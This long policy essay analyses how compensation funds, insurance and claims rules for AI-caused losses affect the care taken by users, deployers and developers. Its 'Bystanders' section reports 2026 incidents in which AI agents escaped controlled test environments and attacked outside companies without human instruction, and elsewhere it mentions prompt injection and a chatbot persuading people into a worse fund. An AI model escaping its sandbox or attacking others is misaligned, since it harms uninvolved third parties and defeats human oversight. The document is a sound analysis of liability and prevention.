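Relying on this agent costs the user and whoever pays the refund a combined £10 more on average than booking in person. But the refund changes the user's decision only for agents between 92% and 96% accurate. Users would rightly rely on a more accurate agent even without the refund.

Experiments suggest that people rely on AI less when mistakes cost them money. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films and offered them advice from an AI system that was nearly always wrong. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and anyone could decline to answer. In an experiment with 843 people, those with money at stake asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the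 six questions and got 16% right, compared with 5.3 questions and 11% for those without. People who had money at stake and no AI advice got 27% right and declined to answer 41% of the questions, compared with 8% declined among those who could ask the AI.

Shaw and Nave's *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* found a larger effect among 450 people solving reasoning puzzles. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the AI, 42% of this group rejected its faulty advice, compared with 20% of the other group. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A refund would remove only the financial incentive, because a user who has to file a claim still learns that something went wrong.

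Having nothing at stake is also more extreme than having a refund, because a refunded traveller still wants the right flights. But the stakes were a few cents, and people may respond more strongly to losing £400. The clearest lesson is that many people accept wrong answers even when errors cost them money, and a refund can't reduce care that those people weren't taking.

A Clemson University trial, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (2026), comes closer to the question by studying how penalties for mistakes affect reliance on AI. Participants count objects in pictures with and without an AI recommendation, and the trial was due to end on 7 October 2026. A smaller penalty works much like a partial refund, so the results should help show how large the effect is.

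Some users can't check AI output well, however strong their incentive. In the pilot study *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), participants' rating of their own ability to verify results fell from 86.4% for simple problems to 59.1% for complex ones. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two index funds, one of which was plainly better. A chatbot promoting the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points, and it was just as persuasive when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. As with deceived fraud victims, refusing refunds would do little good, but making the bank pay might lead it to improve the chatbot.

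Moving losses away from users could even make them more careful. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models an AI maker who chooses how accurate its product is and a user whose reliance on it may harm other people. If users judge the product's accuracy correctly, the best rule makes them fully liable. If they overrate it, shifting some liability to the maker can be better, partly because users may then put more effort into their own judgement. The model is about harm to other people, so it supports refunds only by analogy.

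Users can also take care by choosing a good product, as bank depositors did before deposit insurance. Tausch (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people how much of an imaginary €10,000 they would let an automated adviser invest. Certifying or mathematically verifying the adviser's software made almost no difference to the amount, while news of its success or failure changed how much people trusted it. If real customers also pay little attention to certification and verification, there is less scrutiny for a compensation fund to remove than there was for deposit insurance.

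### Bystanders

The cyberattacks by AI models in 2026 show how little bystanders can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had left controlled test environments and attacked outside companies without direct human instruction, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Nobody reported any damage. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents involving Anthropic's models. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

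The companies the AI agents attacked had no part in the tests and no way of stopping them. They could keep their software up to date, but they already had to do that because of human criminals. Suppose that security spending of £10,000 a year saves a company £50,000 in expected losses, including £1,000 in losses from stray AI agents. If a fund refunded every loss caused by AI, the spending would still save the company £49,000.

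The evidence from driving is probably too reassuring about firms that endanger bystanders. Drivers stay careful partly because they could be hurt themselves. Trout notes that this incentive is missing when the victim is someone else, and expects liability insurance, which covers harm to others, to cause more carelessness than insurance against one's own losses. A developer is not physically hurt when its model damages a stranger's computers, although it may lose customers or staff.

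### Deployers and their insurance

The evidence on UK payment firms applies best to deployers. A bank that runs a payment agent, or an airline with a chatbot, handles thousands of similar cases, so it can count its errors and see what they cost. Payment firms like this improved their controls when they had to fund more refunds. But many deployers have liability insurance, and its terms affect how much of the cost of AI errors they bear.

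Until recently most insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they covered many AI losses by default, which insurers call "silent AI". In late 2025 Trout wrote that brokers expected existing policies to cover most or all kinds of AI loss seen so far, but warned that new exclusions could change this quickly.

The Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026. One removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines broadly enough to include any trained model that can produce text, images, audio, video or code. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) thinks the insurers' worry is reasonable. A badly adjusted AI camera on a production line could pass an entire defective batch, so that one fault leads to thousands of claims.

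*Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are now spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most of the businesses affected haven't checked their cover. But a report described in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) found that most insurers' wording still did not mention AI.

Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of excluding AI. QBE, for example, still covers an ordinary cyber incident if AI caused it. Cover is less certain when an agent causes a loss using access that its owner deliberately gave it, because there may be no attacker and no unauthorised entry. Claims Journal reports that some insurers may decide that cyber policies don't cover a costly decision by an agent working as designed. The business whose agent paid an £8,000 invoice twice could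 easily lack cover for that reason.

A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL cover risks such as false output, a model that performs worse than promised, and copyright infringement. But Erin Kenneally says in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that most companies haven't bought such policies. Her company sells evidence on AI risk to insurers, so she benefits if insurers think they lack it.

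Some insurance comes with supervision. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October 2026, plans to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Insurers can also make cover conditional on audits, inspections or staff training, but it isn't clear how many AI policies include such conditions. Monitoring is a stronger check than a yearly audit because an agent's settings or underlying model can change between audits.

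An insurance exclusion should make a deployer more careful, since the deployer then pays for its own errors. But a firm that wrongly believes it is covered will act as if it were insured. A firm without cover may also be unable to pay its victims. Exclusions therefore strengthen the case for a compensation fund and reduce the risk that insurance will weaken the incentives the fund creates.

### Developers and harm too large to pay for

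Developers can also cause frequent small losses, and for those the evidence on deployers applies to them too. The findings are much harder to apply to rare disasters. Trout's analysis of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, begins with the reasons a developer might take too little care even without insurance:

- It is racing its rivals for market share.
- Safety research is expensive at the outset, and rivals can benefit from the results without paying.
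- A disaster at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power, but that company would bear only part of the damage.
- Young companies backed by investors tend to be overconfident.

Insurance reduces care further, but insurers can sometimes more than make up for it. Charging riskier developers higher premiums makes them pay now for possible future disasters. Insurers can also jointly fund research that no single developer would, as car insurers do through an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes.

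Trout thinks this is unlikely to happen in AI unless governments intervene. He warns against a broad, shallow insurance requirement and prefers a narrow one for disasters that harm outsiders. Ideally, a single specialist insurer, owned by its policyholders, would cover a few major developers. A developer couldn't meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, since it would then mostly be insuring itself.

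One of Trout's conclusions supports no-fault compensation. When a firm has to pay without proof of fault, lawyers have less to argue about, so its insurer gains less by helping it avoid liability and more by preventing harm. The argument is plausible but rests on theory and examples from other industries. Trout doesn't estimate the size of the effect, and his employer could benefit from an insurance requirement.

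Insurance can also help when a firm is "judgment-proof", meaning it can't pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a developer with $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and better testing would halve that chance. The testing is worth $50 million a year to society but only $5 million to the developer, which can't lose more than it has. If the developer must also buy $20 billion of cover, and the insurer lowers the premium to match the reduced risk, the testing becomes worth $15 million to the developer. Trout cites studies of environmental damage finding that firms take less care when they can't pay, and that compulsory insurance can help.

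Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover. He thinks insurance would do little to solve this problem for the largest AI developers because they have so many assets, though it should help with smaller developers. But much of an AI company's value is investors' expectation of future profits, and a disaster caused by its model could destroy that value just when victims need the money.

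Ordinary insurance policies cover little of the loss from a disaster. They almost always exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap what the insurer pays for any one error. If the cap is $5 million, the insurer pays at most $5 million for a data breach, even if it leads to 50 lawsuits. Private insurance therefore can't be making developers much less careful about the largest disasters.

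### Distortions other than moral hazard

Insurance can increase losses without making policyholders less careful. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a memo that applies a 2003 paper by Christopher Parsons to AI, uses "moral hazard" only for changes in the policyholder's behaviour. It treats the reactions of claimants, courts and insurers separately.

Moral hazard might lead an insured AI lab to test its models less thoroughly or release them sooner. The lab might also choose safeguards that look good to the insurer but do little to reduce danger. After an accident, it might delay withdrawing a faulty model because the insurer is sharing the cost.

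Claimants may sue a firm because they know it has insurance. RAND research cited in the memo found that 42% to 50% of claims for minor car injuries were exaggerated or had no merit. Courts and lawmakers may also extend liability because insurers can bear the cost. A compensation fund could face both problems, which would raise its spending even if every developer remained as careful as before.

If insurers put two labs in the same price band when only one tests its models properly, the careful lab subsidises the careless one. This reduces care, and the remedy is better information about each lab, since an excess would not correct the price. Trout also describes "charity hazard", in which firms take more risks because they expect the government to rescue them. A fund that relied on taxpayers could encourage this even if no developer had insurance.

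### Observing care, pricing claims and tracing causes

Whoever pays for AI harm can reward users for taking care only if they can see that care was taken. AI makes this easier in some ways. A bank can't tell whether a customer rang the builder before paying, but the platform behind an AI agent can record whether the user opened the payment list before approving it. However, a user can open the list without reading it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people supervise AI agents, concludes that the amount of interaction is not in itself evidence of effective oversight.

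Holstein and colleagues' experiment shows how rewarding visible effort can go wrong. They asked 180 people to label distorted pictures with an AI system's help. One group earned a bonus for correct answers they worked out for themselves. This group simply accepted 13% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 51% in the group without a bonus, but its accuracy was slightly lower. Much of the extra effort was for show. People said they would solve a picture themselves and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% without the bonus.

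A developer's care is harder to observe, and its losses reveal less about it. Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, describe the total loss from a diagnostic system roughly as

total loss = number of users × (loss per user that effort can reduce + loss per user from unforeseeable behaviour).

The insurer can see a developer's total losses but not how much effort the developer put into preventing them. In car insurance, good and bad luck average out over many drivers. With AI, the number of users multiplies both the part of the loss that depends on the developer's care and the part that depends on luck, so adding users doesn't help the insurer tell a careless developer from an unlucky one.

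Claims also have to be frequent enough for insurers to base prices on them. Suppose that well-run payment agents cause 100 claims per million payments and badly run ones cause 200. A deployer that handles a million payments a year can expect 100 claims if it is careful and 200 if it is careless, a difference too large for chance to obscure. A deployer that handles 5,000 can expect half a claim if it is careful and one if it is careless. Even the careless firm has a 37% chance of a year without claims, compared with 61% for the careful firm. For a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, even a century of records would probably contain no claims.

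A large deployer's claims can also rise for reasons beyond its control, because thousands of firms may use the same version of a developer's model. The memo compares this with the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which affected about 8.5 million Windows devices and may have cost insurers up to $1.5 billion. If a model update had a similar effect, insurers looking at claims records would mistake careful deployers for careless ones.

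The last difference is whether anyone can trace the harm to one system. When an agent pays an invoice twice, the business knows which agent did it. A company whose network has been broken into may not know that the intruder was an AI model, or whose model it was. In the 2026 incidents, the developers disclosed that the intruders were their models. Tracing is harder still if several firms have adapted the same open model or if many systems each contributed a little to the harm.

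Courts have sometimes compensated people who couldn't show which company had harmed them. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California allowed women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, to claim from its manufacturers according to market share. If AI developers paid on that basis, they would have the same incentive to take care as under a fund that charged firms by size. Replacing lawsuits with a fund therefore need not weaken deterrence where nobody can trace the harm to a particular developer.

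## How developers and deployers should pay into a fund

Suppose a deployer's AI agents cause £300,000 of claims a year. It could prevent £200,000 of those claims by checking each payment against past invoices, which would cost £120,000. The checks would save £80,000 more than they cost, but the deployer will pay for them only if its own bill falls by more than £120,000. That depends on how the compensation fund raises its money. In the table, ten firms contribute to the fund, which collects each year what it pays out.

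| How the fund raises the money | What the deployer saves by preventing £200,000 of claims | Does it buy the checks? |
|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Almost nothing | No |
| Flat levy, shared equally by ten firms | £20,000 | No |
| Each claim split 50:50 with the developer | £100,000 | No |
| 60% of the contribution set by the firm's own claims, 40% pooled | £128,000 | Yes |
| Each firm pays its own claims | £200,000 | Yes |

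In the fourth row, the deployer saves £120,000 on the part that follows its own claims, plus a tenth of the £80,000 that would otherwise have gone into the pool. If a share *e* of contributions is experience-rated and *n* firms split the rest equally, a firm's saving on each £1 of claims it prevents is

*e* + (1 − *e*)/*n*.

The checks cost 60p for each £1 of claims they prevent. With ten firms, the deployer therefore buys them if

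*e* + (1 − *e*)/10 ≥ 0.6, or *e* ≥ 0.5/0.9 ≈ 56%.

With 1,000 firms the break-even share is almost exactly 60%.

The 56% share applies only to this precaution. A precaution that cost 80p per £1 of claims prevented would need an experience-rated share of about 78%. Any pooling therefore removes the financial incentive for some worthwhile precautions, starting with those that only just pay for themselves. Under a 60:40 formula among ten firms, each firm still saves money by taking any precaution that costs less than 64p per £1 of claims prevented.

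Making each firm pay its own claims, as UK banks did for no-blame refunds after they gave up their shared fund, preserves its full incentive to take care. But without a pool, the victims of a bankrupt deployer get nothing. For deployers with frequent claims, a reasonable compromise is to base at least 60% of each deployer's contribution on its own claims record and pool the rest.

### Splitting claims between deployer and developer

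The 50:50 split fails in this example because the deployer bears only 50p of each £1 paid out, and the precaution costs 60p. UK payment firms split refunds equally, which works if each side has precautions costing less than 50p per £1. If the deployer's best precaution costs 60p and the developer's costs 30p, charging the deployer 65% and the developer 35% gives both a financial reason to act. If both precautions cost more than 50p, no split does this, and the fund would have to charge the two firms more in total than it pays the victim.

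Contracts can sometimes correct a bad split. The developer also saves £100,000 if the deployer installs the checks, so it could offer £40,000 towards them. The deployer would then gain £20,000 and the developer £60,000. LawAI, commenting on California's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), recommended letting developers, users and intermediaries reallocate liability among themselves by contract, except for harm to third parties, who have no contract to negotiate.

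A developer can make such a deal with one large customer, but it would struggle to do so with 50,000 small ones whose checks it can't see. The fund should therefore charge most of each loss to whichever firm could have prevented it more cheaply. The deployer would pay most of the loss if a payment limit would have caught the error, and the developer would pay most of it if the same error appeared at many deployers after a model update.

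### Taxes and flat levies

The United States funds one vaccine injury scheme with general government money and another with a flat levy. The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program covers products used in declared emergencies, such as COVID-19 vaccines. Congress finances it through annual budgets and protects manufacturers from lawsuits, so an injury costs the manufacturer almost nothing.

Public money has not made the programme generous either. By March 2026 it had received 14,733 claims, decided about half of them and found 135 eligible, according to KFF. It had paid 81 claims, 60 of them for less than $10,000. A demanding standard of proof explains part of this, but KFF also reports that staff and resources have not kept up with claims.

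The older National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which covers routine vaccines, is funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents (Rizek 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*). The tax on a dose against measles, mumps and rubella is therefore $2.25, regardless of which firm makes it or how many injuries that firm's product has caused.

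The tax used to vary with the type of vaccine. Before 1997, the rate was $4.56 for the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, but only 6 cents for the version without whooping cough, according to notes in the U.S. Code. Parents' fears about the combined vaccine had produced a surge of claims in the programme's early years. But manufacturers of the same type of vaccine paid the same rate, so none could lower its rate by making a safer one.

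An AI fund could likewise charge more for agents that spend money than for those that draft emails. That would make firms think harder about where to use agents, but not about how well to build them.

The flat-levy row in the table makes this kind of scheme look better than it is, because it assumes that contributions fall when claims fall. In the 2025 financial year the vaccine programme's trust fund spent $314 million and still held $4.66 billion at the end, enough for almost 15 years at that rate. It earned more from interest ($169 million) than from the tax ($131 million). With reserves that large and a rate fixed by Congress, a manufacturer that prevented injuries would probably see no change in its tax. Erdélyi and Erdélyi acknowledge that collecting money in advance can make firms pay more than necessary. They still prefer it for AI, because the money is ready when victims need it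 and firms are more likely to accept risk-based charges.

A bill introduced in July 2026, the *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act of 2025* (2026), would raise the levy to $2.20 and extend it to vaccines such as those for COVID-19, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, has called the compensation programme corrupt, without giving evidence, and some lawmakers want to replace or abolish it.

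The vaccine injury compensation programme is poor evidence that a flat levy is safe for AI. Between 2006 and 2024 it found fewer than two injuries eligible for compensation per million doses, but regulators had approved every one of those vaccines before use. Most AI systems need no such approval, so under a flat levy their makers would have much less reason to be careful than vaccine makers do.

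### Charging the whole industry after a disaster

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States. The owner of each nuclear site buys $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors split the excess equally per reactor, up to about $158 million each. With 95 reactors, the insurance and these payments provide about $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Beyond that, Congress decides whether to pay more.

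After a $10 billion reactor accident, the site's insurance would pay the first $500 million, and each reactor's owner would then owe $100 million. The owner of the damaged reactor would owe the same as every other owner, about 1% of the total. Charges are capped at $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take about four years. Erdélyi and Erdélyi make a related criticism, that charges after the event fall on firms when they may already be in trouble.

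The equal charge gives a reactor owner little reason to protect the public, but it gives the other 94 a reason to monitor that owner. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a similar arrangement that would make frontier AI firms collectively liable for catastrophic damage so that they monitor one another. If five firms shared the cost equally, each would pay 20p of every £1, compared with 1p for a reactor owner, and so would have a far stronger incentive.

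American reactor owners police one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The institute inspects plants and gives operators report cards. According to Trout, it once got a plant owner's two most senior executives fired by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator.

This cannot be credited to the shared charge, because no American accident has ever cost enough to trigger it. Even Three Mile Island cost insurers only about $71 million. Trout credits the owners' concern for their shared reputation and the threat of tougher regulation. Owners also stand to lose a very expensive reactor in an accident, whereas an AI developer may still have a working model after it harms strangers. Under Friedman's proposal, firms would also have to let rivals examine their unreleased systems.

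Critics call the American cap on liability for nuclear accidents a subsidy. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while the cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Trout, writing about AI, replies that a high enough cap does little to reduce care, because firms probably stop adding precautions once the potential damage passes a certain level.

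Supporters point to how quickly money reaches victims. The US nuclear regulator's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes how insurers advanced living expenses to families evacuated during the Three Mile Island accident. The families later returned several thousand dollars they hadn't spent.

For AI, a charge after the event is best kept for losses too large for the fund to cover. It can raise money for victims, but developers need a reason to take care long before a disaster happens.

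### Measuring risk when claims are too rare

Experience rating can't give developers a reason to take care when claims are so rare, so the fund would have to charge for estimated risk instead. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a £10 billion disaster, an expected loss of £10 million a year. Better testing would halve that chance and cost £2 million a year. If the fund charges the expected loss and inspectors detect the full improvement, the developer's contribution falls by £5 million, more than the testing costs. If they detect only a third of it, the contribution falls by about £1.7 million, and the developer has no financial reason to do the testing. The testing saves the developer money only if the fund detects more than 40% of the improvement.

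Nuclear insurers have done something like this for decades. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells liability cover to US reactors, inspects each site and can add a surcharge to its premium. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. Trout reports that the insurers' ratings agree to some extent with the regulator's reports and with the industry institute's private safety index, so the ratings seem to reflect actual safety.

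The insurers also judged the overall risk better than the government did. Premiums in 1981 implied about one serious accident per 400 years of running a reactor, while a government-commissioned study had estimated one per 20,000. A 1992 analysis of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. Premiums usually include a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers' figure may reflect caution more than better information, but caution is useful in a fund that covers disasters.

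Reactors are much easier to inspect than AI models, whose capabilities change with each release. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to price the risk of individual AI companies. Trout accepts much of this, but answers that even crude charges based on the size of a company's operations would make the company pay for spreading a risky product widely. Such charges would not reward the testing in the example, though, because testing more does not change the developer's size.

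In Trout's case studies, insurers priced nuclear accidents and large cyberattacks fairly well because they knew to expect them. They had not priced the attacks of 11 September 2001 or COVID-19 business closures because they had not considered events of that kind. An AI fund could make the same mistake, so it should pay people to look for new kinds of disaster as well as to estimate how likely the known ones are.

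Developers might not find enough private cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects premiums of roughly 6% to 10% of the amount insured for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. At that rate, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Insurers would probably not offer cover well above $500 million. Trout would prefer that developers jointly own an insurer and lend it engineers, as nuclear firms do. If they failed to set one up, the government could force insurers to form a joint pool.

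### Minimum standards

Requiring firms to meet safety standards can make them careful even when their contributions are flat. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which belongs jointly to the owners of American reactors, covers damage to a plant only if its owner is a member of the industry's safety institute. Some cyber insurers require clients to use multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require protection against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or website take control of an AI system.

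A compensation fund should pay a careless firm's victims and then make the firm bear the cost of those claims, rather than punish the firm by withholding their compensation. Suppose the deployer in the first example pays a flat levy but must install the £120,000 checks to qualify for pooling. With the checks, it pays £120,000 plus a tenth of the remaining £100,000 of claims, or £130,000 in all. Without them, it pays £300,000, so it installs them.

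The threat would enforce a bad rule just as effectively. If the checks cost £250,000, they wouldn't be worth having, because they would prevent only £200,000 of claims. The deployer would still install them, because £260,000 is less than £300,000. Experience rating avoids this mistake, since the firm compares the cost of a precaution with its own claims and the fund doesn't need to know which precautions work. Standards should therefore be few and cheap to meet, such as payment limits, a working stop button and logs that the fund can read. They matter most for firms with too few claims for experience rating.

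### Recourse and lawsuits

The older US vaccine programme already has a right of recourse. The law requires any money recovered to go into the programme's trust fund, according to a budget note in OpenOMB's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Trust Fund*.

Under a flat levy, recourse affects a firm's incentives in the same way as experience rating. In the ten-firm example, the deployer would buy the checks only if the fund recovered at least about 56% of what it paid. The fund is unlikely to recover that much across thousands of small claims, because it would have to prove fault in each one. Erdélyi and Erdélyi note that critics see little practical difference between ordinary litigation and a no-fault scheme that routinely seeks recourse.

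The fund should seek to recover compensation from a firm only when doing so is cheap or when contributions can't give the firm enough reason to take care. This includes cases where a firm broke a minimum standard, hid an incident or never joined the fund. If a firm can't produce the logs it was required to keep, the fund could presume the firm was at fault, which would save much of the cost of an investigation.

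When several developers contributed to a disaster, the Future of Life Institute's draft law would make them jointly and severally liable, so a claimant could collect the whole sum from any one of them. That developer could then recover part of it from the others according to how much of the harm each had caused. A fund with the same right as a claimant could leave the developers to argue over their shares after the victims had been paid.

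Whether victims should keep the right to sue is more contested. People covered by the older vaccine programme must claim from it before they can sue, and may still be able to sue if it rejects their claim. Most people who claim under the emergency programme can't sue afterwards. Price-Anderson lets victims sue but directs all liability to the reactor's owner, which spares the companies that supplied the equipment. Trout thinks concentrating liability this way makes insurance cheaper and gives insurers more reason to prevent harm. For AI, it would also give every other firm in the supply chain less reason to take care.

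LawAI, like Weil, defends lawsuits because they work even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, defends, with qualifications, negligence claims against the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems that others build on. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* grants that advocates of liability have a point, but compares them with earlier reformers of accident law who also believed they were doing good.

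Lawsuits can also reveal facts that an industry would rather hide. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other reactor owners pressured them to settle, and they abruptly did. Firms that share costs or a reputation may monitor each other closely but still prefer to keep what they find from the public.

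The order of claims in the older vaccine programme would suit AI. Victims would go to the fund first and could sue if it refused them. Those who accepted a payment would give the fund their right to sue.

### Disputed causes, hidden incidents and small firms

If a formula bases a firm's contribution on its own claims, someone must decide which firm each claim counts against. When an AI agent pays the wrong supplier, the deployer may blame the model and the developer may blame the deployer's settings. Under the 60:40 formula, a £100,000 claim costs the firm held responsible £64,000, so both firms have reason to hire lawyers. Tran also expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Fixed rules for common cases would be cheaper than investigating each one, though they would sometimes charge the wrong firm.

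Firms would also have a reason to hide incidents, as some Dutch drivers hid scrapes to protect their discounts. Reporting a £10,000 claim would cost the deployer £6,400. If the fund discovers one hidden claim in four, the penalty for hiding it must exceed £25,600 for reporting to be cheaper on average. The deployer could also privately offer the victim £6,000, which would save it £400 and leave the fund unaware of a fault that might be affecting other people. Victims should therefore be able to claim directly from the fund, and deployers should have to tell their customers that it exists.

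Experience rating is hardest on small firms. Suppose a small deployer normally causes £5,000 of claims a year and then has a single claim of £300,000. The 60:40 formula would charge it £192,000 for that claim, which might close the business. Spreading the charge over five years would reduce it to £38,400 a year. Charging small firms close to their industry's average, as American workers' compensation insurers do, protects them from one unlucky year but gives them little reward for being careful. A fund that did the same would have to rely on minimum standards to keep those firms careful.

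Tran is especially concerned about small firms in poorer countries, and argues that public money would reduce their burden. Public money already does this for small operators in the nuclear industry. Reactors below 100 megawatts are outside the shared second layer and need at most $74 million of insurance, after which the federal government covers damage up to a total of $560 million. That is defensible if small reactors can cause only small accidents. But a small AI company can adapt a powerful open model and cause harm far out of proportion to its revenue, so its contribution should depend on what its system can do as well as on its revenue.

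## How claims rules can keep users careful, and how to test them

Contributions influence only the firms that pay them. Users don't contribute, so a fund can affect their care only through how much it pays out and on what conditions. The table gives reasonable starting terms, but the amounts are guesses that a trial should correct.

| Rule | User | Deployer claiming for its own loss | Bystander |
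|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed excess | £100 per claim | None | None |
| Percentage share | None | 20% of each claim | None |
| Cap | None, or a very high one | £10,000 per incident | None |
| Gross negligence | Lower payment for a few listed acts | Must meet minimum standards | None |
| Specific warnings | Lower payment if such warnings are usually right | The same, plus recalls and safety updates | None |
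| Reporting deadline | 13 months from discovery | 30 days from discovery | Ordinary legal time limits |
| Vulnerability waiver | Yes | Only for very small businesses | Not needed |

### What claimants should bear

A fixed excess is the cheapest rule to run, because nobody has to judge how the claimant behaved. It also gives users a reason to make checks that leave no record, such as ringing a builder or reading a hotel's reviews. UK payment firms can choose whether to charge one. Frontier Economics found that firms that had stayed outside the voluntary code charged an excess on 93% of claims, and former code firms on 53%. Customers can hardly respond to a charge that varies by bank and that many have never heard of. An AI fund should set one amount, and the agent should display it whenever the user approves a payment.

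However, an excess rules out small claims. If an agent wrongly spends £30 of each user's money, no user has a reason to report it, and the firm avoids the charge. The fund should therefore drop the excess when the platform's log shows an error that the user couldn't have seen before the money left.

A percentage share grows with the loss. At 20%, an individual would bear £10,000 of a £50,000 loss, which few could afford. A percentage suits deployers better, partly because it gives them a stake in every claim, which a yearly excess may not. *Shifted deductibles for high risks* (van Kleef et al., 2009) shows that in health insurance the effect of an excess depends on how likely the patient is to exceed it. A patient who is certain to use up a yearly excess saves nothing by skipping a visit. Likewise, a deployer with 200 claims a year might use up its excess in January and have no stake in the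 rest.

Even so, making users bear 20% of a loss is often too little to keep them careful. The business with the duplicate invoice would have to bear 62.5% of the loss before a weekly check of its payment list was worth the cost, and few firms would want cover that left them with so much of the loss. The fund would do better to require software that flags repeated invoice numbers, and to rely on the user's share of the loss to encourage precautions that nobody thought to list.

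A cap does little to keep individuals careful and can hurt a few of them badly. On the 108 claims that exceeded the UK limit in the first year, firms voluntarily paid £2.9 million above it and left victims with £5.3 million in losses, or about £49,000 per claim. Those losses equal roughly 3% of what firms refunded in total, although investment scams that victims have yet to report may raise the figure. A cap makes more sense for deployers. If the fund pays at most £10,000 per incident, a business has a reason to require human approval for anything larger.

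### What claimants should have to do

The main attraction of excluding gross negligence is that ordinary mistakes stay covered. But the exclusion does nothing to encourage ordinary checks, and people disagree about what "gross negligence" means. A consumer group told Frontier Economics about two victims with similar cases, one of whom got a refund within five days while the other's bank flatly refused. At most firms, one or two claims in 100 led to a complaint to the ombudsman, compared with between four and 13 at four firms outside the code.

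For users of AI, a short list of careless acts would work better than a general phrase. It might include switching off a payment limit or continuing to use an agent after a recall notice. Halving the payment in these cases would also leave less to dispute than refusing it. Deployers have staff and legal advice, so the fund can hold them to its minimum standards instead.

A duty to heed warnings is easier to enforce, because the platform can record what it showed and what the user did next. But platforms can protect themselves by warning about everything. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong, and a warning catches 80% of the wrong ones but appears on 5% of all payments. Fewer than 2% of those warnings are right, so it is sensible to click through them. If the warning catches just as many wrong payments but appears on only 0.2% of the total, 40% of the warnings are right and ignoring one is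 careless. The fund could count a warning against a user only if the platform can show that at least a quarter of such warnings are right, so that platforms would gain nothing by adding vague ones.

Prompt reporting sometimes gets money back and lets the developer fix a fault before it affects other people. But a strict deadline penalises people who discover the harm late, and the effects of bad medical or investment advice may take years to appear. The reporting period should therefore start when the user discovers the loss. A reward may work better than a penalty, so the fund could halve the excess for anyone who reports within two days.

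Waiving the excess for vulnerable people is sound in principle, but UK firms decide who is vulnerable after the loss, when their own money is at stake, and they classify 17% of claims as involving a vulnerable person. An AI platform could instead let users register a need in advance, which would remove the excess and add confirmations. The compensation fund should also waive the excess when the system misled the user, as the chatbot promoting the worse index fund did.

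Most businesses don't need a waiver, but very small ones, such as a two-person bakery, are more like consumers than like banks. The UK refund rule treats businesses with fewer than ten staff like individuals if their turnover or balance sheet is no more than €2 million. An AI fund could use the same definition.

### Why bystanders should face none of these rules

The Australian mayor in the ChatGPT case could not have taken any precaution, so a £100 excess would have cost him money without making him more careful. A reporting deadline would also be unfair to bystanders like him, who may learn of the harm late or never find out that an AI system caused it. The time limits that apply to any lawsuit are enough for their claims.

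Some bystanders contribute to their own injuries, for instance by stepping into the road without looking. Under Dutch case law, a pedestrian or cyclist under 14 who is injured by a motor vehicle recovers full damages, and an older one recovers at least half, unless the accident was beyond the driver's control. An AI fund could go further and pay bystanders in full unless they caused the harm on purpose. Fear of injury already gives pedestrians a strong reason to look, and someone whose data an agent leaks usually had no visible danger to watch for.

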